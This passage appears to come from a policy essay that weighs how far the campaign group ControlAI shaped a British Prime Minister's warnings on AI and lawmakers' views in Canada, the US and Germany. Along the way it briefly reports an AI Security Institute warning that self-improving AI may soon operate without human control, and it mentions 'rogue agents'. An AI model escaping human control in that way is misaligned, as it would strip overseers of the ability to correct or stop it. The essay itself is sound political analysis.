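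De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), sent Burnham a warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November, the day before he spoke. They wrote the passage he read to MPs about AI advancing faster than people's ability to control it. They also made the remark, quoted by The Straits Times, that AI which improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes some of the institute's evidence. AISI had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone doubled every eight months, or nearly tripled each year. By February it was doubling in under five months, or growing more than fivefold a year, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster.

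Some people told ControlAI that quiet, technical work achieves more than a public campaign, and AISI's role supports them. Sunak's government created the institute a year before the parliamentary briefings began, and Henry de Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI. Burnham took his main argument from AISI's letter, and apparently trusted it because the institute had tested the models itself. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, thinks Burnham became "truly exercised" about AI only because of the DWP attack and the letter.

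Judging by the guardrails' text alone, Anthropic or AISI is also more likely than ControlAI to have influenced the Prime Minister. Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI development in November. According to IBTimes UK, he proposed risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development. Burnham spoke to him and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, two days before the hearing. Burnham's list and Amodei's both include disclosure and independent checks, and neither includes a ban.

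None of the commentators in The Week's review of the press mentions ControlAI. This is weak evidence that the campaign had no influence, because journalists rarely trace policy changes to campaigns among backbenchers. The group could have had an indirect effect that nobody noticed. For example, if ministers had grown used to questions about superintelligence, Burnham may have found it less embarrassing to talk about losing control of AI.

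### How to find out ControlAI's share

The study acknowledges that it is not known which parliamentarians would have reached the same views without a briefing. It still concludes that ControlAI was clearly the major contributor to parliamentarians speaking out, because lawmakers had acknowledged the risk of extinction so strongly only in Britain. This is persuasive for the Lords debates, since several speakers thanked ControlAI by name. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence, because Britain also hosted the Bletchley summit, has the best-known AI testing institute and is home to Google DeepMind, so its lawmakers had more reasons than most to take an interest.

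The most useful evidence about Burnham would be the documents his advisers wrote between July and November. They would show whose proposals officials compared, when somebody first suggested the G20, and whether anyone cited the letter from the 70 lawmakers. People can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but officials may withhold advice on policy still in development. Interviews with advisers after they leave office are a more realistic source.

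ControlAI's own claims about its access are weak evidence that it reached Burnham's team. The group says on its website that it has briefed the Prime Minister's office and presented its draft bill to No. 10, but it was already making both claims by early May 2026, before Burnham became Prime Minister. The briefing and the draft went to his predecessor's advisers, many of whom will have left when Burnham took over. A record of contact with Burnham's own team before 22 September would be stronger evidence.

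Comparing Burnham with the leaders of other countries would also help show whether the campaign influenced him. The leaders of France, Japan and Australia heard about the same rogue agents and the same resignation, but ControlAI has no comparable campaign in those countries. If they became as worried as Burnham over the same months, the campaign probably made little difference to him. ControlAI's case is stronger if he became more worried than even the leaders whose countries have their own testing institutes.

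### Canada, the United States and Germany

If ControlAI's briefings work because of how its staff give them, they should also work outside Britain. The best evidence comes from Canada, where one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Canada has 448 federal lawmakers, counting both chambers, so that is more than a fifth of them. The rate is about 11 a month, while the British team of three managed

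160 meetings ÷ (16 months × 3 people) ≈ 3.3 a month each.

The comparison makes Canada look somewhat better than it should, because two people attend each British briefing and the British team also works on debates, amendments and a bill. Elsewhere, the EA Forum study puts the Canadian total at 89 lawmakers in about six months. If both figures are right, the total rose by only 11 in the next three months, perhaps because most of the willing members had already met ControlAI.

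In June 2026 more than 30 Canadian lawmakers supported a campaign by ControlAI to prohibit superintelligence. That is about 30% of those the group had met, close to the one in three who signed after the early British briefings, although the British lawmakers were supporting regulation rather than a ban. ControlAI may have been too cautious in Britain, where it chose a milder text, since more than 70 lawmakers there would also ask for a ban in September 2026. The study also credits the Canadian employee with prompting several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Canada is a favourable place for the campaign, though, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most famous scientists to warn about extinction, live there, and many Canadian politicians had heard of them long before ControlAI made contact.

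Members of the US Congress are harder to reach. By spring 2026, ControlAI had briefed 18 of them and had also met staff in more than 90 congressional offices, about a sixth of the total. The group can clearly get meetings, but usually with an assistant. It has also shared a draft bill with offices in both parties. Miotti says the draft would ban only superintelligence and let other AI development continue. The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced would pause the most advanced AI in general, so they evidently did not just adopt ControlAI's text. Leahy promoted their bill on ControlAI's behalf, but nobody has shown that ControlAI persuaded either man to write it.

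Miotti's case for an American ban also differs from the 2024 plan, in which an international commission would inspect members' computing power. He now writes that a worldwide ban "does not mean a global regulator". He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and use the West's control over chips to stop everyone else from building it. This suits a Congress that distrusts international bodies, but it would be much harder to persuade China to accept it.

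The campaign had barely started in Germany by spring 2026. An April copy of the German campaign statement on ControlAI's website lists one named supporter, the Bundestag member Matthias David Mieves. The statement calls for a ban, but it says "Canada should negotiate" the international agreement and invites members of the House of Lords to sign. ControlAI had evidently reused its Canadian and British pages without checking them.

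ControlAI could have tested its method much better in Germany than in Britain, because so few German lawmakers had heard from it. It could have picked 315 of the Bundestag's 630 members at random, briefed those who agreed to meet, and left the other 315 alone for six months. Suppose 32 members of the first group and 16 of the second then spoke publicly about superintelligence. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50, and events such as a cyberattack would affect both groups equally. Members talk to one another, so the test would probably understate the briefings' effect. Almost the only drawback would be a delay in contacting half of the Bundestag, and unlike a count of signatures, the test would measure what the briefings add.
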